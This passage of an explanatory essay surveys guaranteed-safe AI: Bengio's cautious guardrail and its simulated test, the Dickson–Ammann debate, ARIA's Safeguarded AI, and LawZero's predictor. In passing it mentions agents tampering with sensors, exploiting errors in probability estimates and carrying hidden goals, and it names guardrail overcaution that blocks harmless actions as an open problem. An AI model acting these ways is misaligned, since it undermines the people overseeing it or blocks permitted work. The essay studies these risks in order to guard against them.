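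A sensor that mislabels harm is a problem even for this method. The theories "the log shows an intrusion when one occurs" and "the log shows whatever the sensor records" make the same predictions until the sensor first fails, after which the second fits the data better. According to Bengio and colleagues, if α is small enough, both theories probably stay on the list until then. An agent that follows the more cautious one could therefore avoid tampering with the sensor, provided that tampering is harm under the true theory. This doesn't help if the sensor was faulty from the start.

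The method was tested on a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. Random noise also affects the reward. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends, so high rewards are dangerous, much as quick deliveries are in the care home. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeds a set limit. Each version played 10,000 games of up to 25 steps.

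With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. The game has 1,024 equally likely hidden lists, so the theorem with δ = 0.05 requires α to be below about one in 20,000. The guarantee therefore applies only to extremely cautious settings, not to the ones that allowed a useful amount of activity.

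More data won't always reduce this caution. The theory "the direct route is safe until next Tuesday and disastrous afterwards" fits any record that ends before Tuesday. If its prior is high enough, the guardrail keeps considering it and blocks the route when Tuesday comes. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution as an open problem, along with the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in the estimated probabilities. Their bound also covers only one action at a time, so it has the same weakness as the step-by-step shields. With a limit of 10% per action, even a guardrail given the true risks allowed many explosions.

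### Can a model of an open setting be both true and useful?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. For example, engineers formally verified that software bugs would not cause the lander carrying the Perseverance rover to Mars to fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower a 50% failure rate only to about 40%.

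Living things are harder still to model. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting conditions is also hard, since a map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop formally verified software, but argues that doing this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

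Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove a machine safe, and it doesn't require complete data about the starting conditions. Modellers call this a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that can happen and perhaps much that can't. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who works on a British programme in this field, also objects that Dickson says the proposal promises zero failures, when its specifications can include probabilities.

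Some of Dickson's examples also ask for more than the proposal requires. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that a DNA machine could come with a proof that it can't make any of a list of known pathogens, which wouldn't require simulating a body. This narrower proof seems much more feasible, but it gives no protection against harmful sequences that aren't on the list. In terms of the six checks, the model becomes easier to check, but the constraint may omit what matters.

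The central disagreement is about whether people can be modelled soundly. One critic asked in reply to Ammann's post how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. In the care home, a model in which residents may do anything at any time is sound. But a resident can then withdraw consent just after the robot has entered, leaving it in an occupied bedroom without consent, so the robot is certain to keep the rule only if it never enters. To permit any visits, the designer has to exclude some behaviour or assign it a probability, and the model may then be false.

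Ammann's example of a good simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation modeled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat most human players. But Ammann acknowledges that this model has no certified limit on its error, so the example is evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can be sound.

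Ammann would also monitor the system at run time and switch to a backup if the observations don't match the model. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, so checking the model is part of using the proof. Another critic, in the comments on the same post, overlooked this condition when calling monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

A backup controller can also make the proof easier. In one design Ammann describes, the main controller may act only while a simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety, so the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead. This suits a robot that can stop before the threshold. It is less useful for harm that happens in an instant, since a robot that has walked in on someone undressing can't undo it by leaving.

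Dickson's last objection is that when one organisation gives another a proof about a system, the buyer can check the proof's logic but will find it much harder to confirm that the proof describes the system actually in use. The user of a chatbot that runs on its provider's computers has no way to confirm this. Ammann's programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026) accepts that a buyer needs good reason to trust that a proof concerns the system in question, but leaves the problem of providing that assurance to further research.

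### Where the work stands in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas, in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. The programme's aims have since changed, but the original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

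In November 2025, Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that AI was improving faster than expected. The programme had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for its tools, but ordinary models would probably soon be capable enough, so the programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools themselves. Ammann, who has since become director, adds in the 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

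The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it has a budget of £59 million and is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, though the first-round projects will run to completion. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

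This brings the programme closer to what Dickson thought feasible, because code is already a formal object and needs much less modelling than a building full of people. But it doesn't settle the debate, because ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not a failed attempt to model an open setting.

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, still aims at general-purpose AI. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system that predicts what will happen without goals of its own. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero in September 2026 (LawZero, 2026).

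The safety argument appears in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Training teaches the predictor to distinguish "someone said X" from "X is true", and never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues then group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

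C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Showing that R and C are small is harder than multiplying them. The paper argues that both are small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and nothing in training rewards them. But this is an argument about plausibility, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with experiments proposed to test them.

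The theorem covers hidden goals but not an honest predictor's mistakes. It also defines danger by what the data and the prior imply, which may differ from the true danger. For example, if a care home's log omits intrusions on sleeping residents, an honest predictor trained on it could underestimate the risk of them, and the theorem would not cover that error.

The design does account for one human response, staff reacting to the reported risk. Suppose staff stop watching the robot whenever the guardrail reports a risk of 0.1%, and the risk then rises to 1%. The predictor can forecast the risk that would result from reporting each possible figure, and separate software can choose a figure that would still be accurate after staff hear it. This works only if the predictor correctly forecasts how staff would react.

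AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs in large numbers and at falling cost. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of ten results on problems that had been stalled for at least a decade. This makes the verifier cheaper, but it doesn't provide the model of the care home or the rule about consent. Ammann expects that, as proving scales up, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to understand and check.
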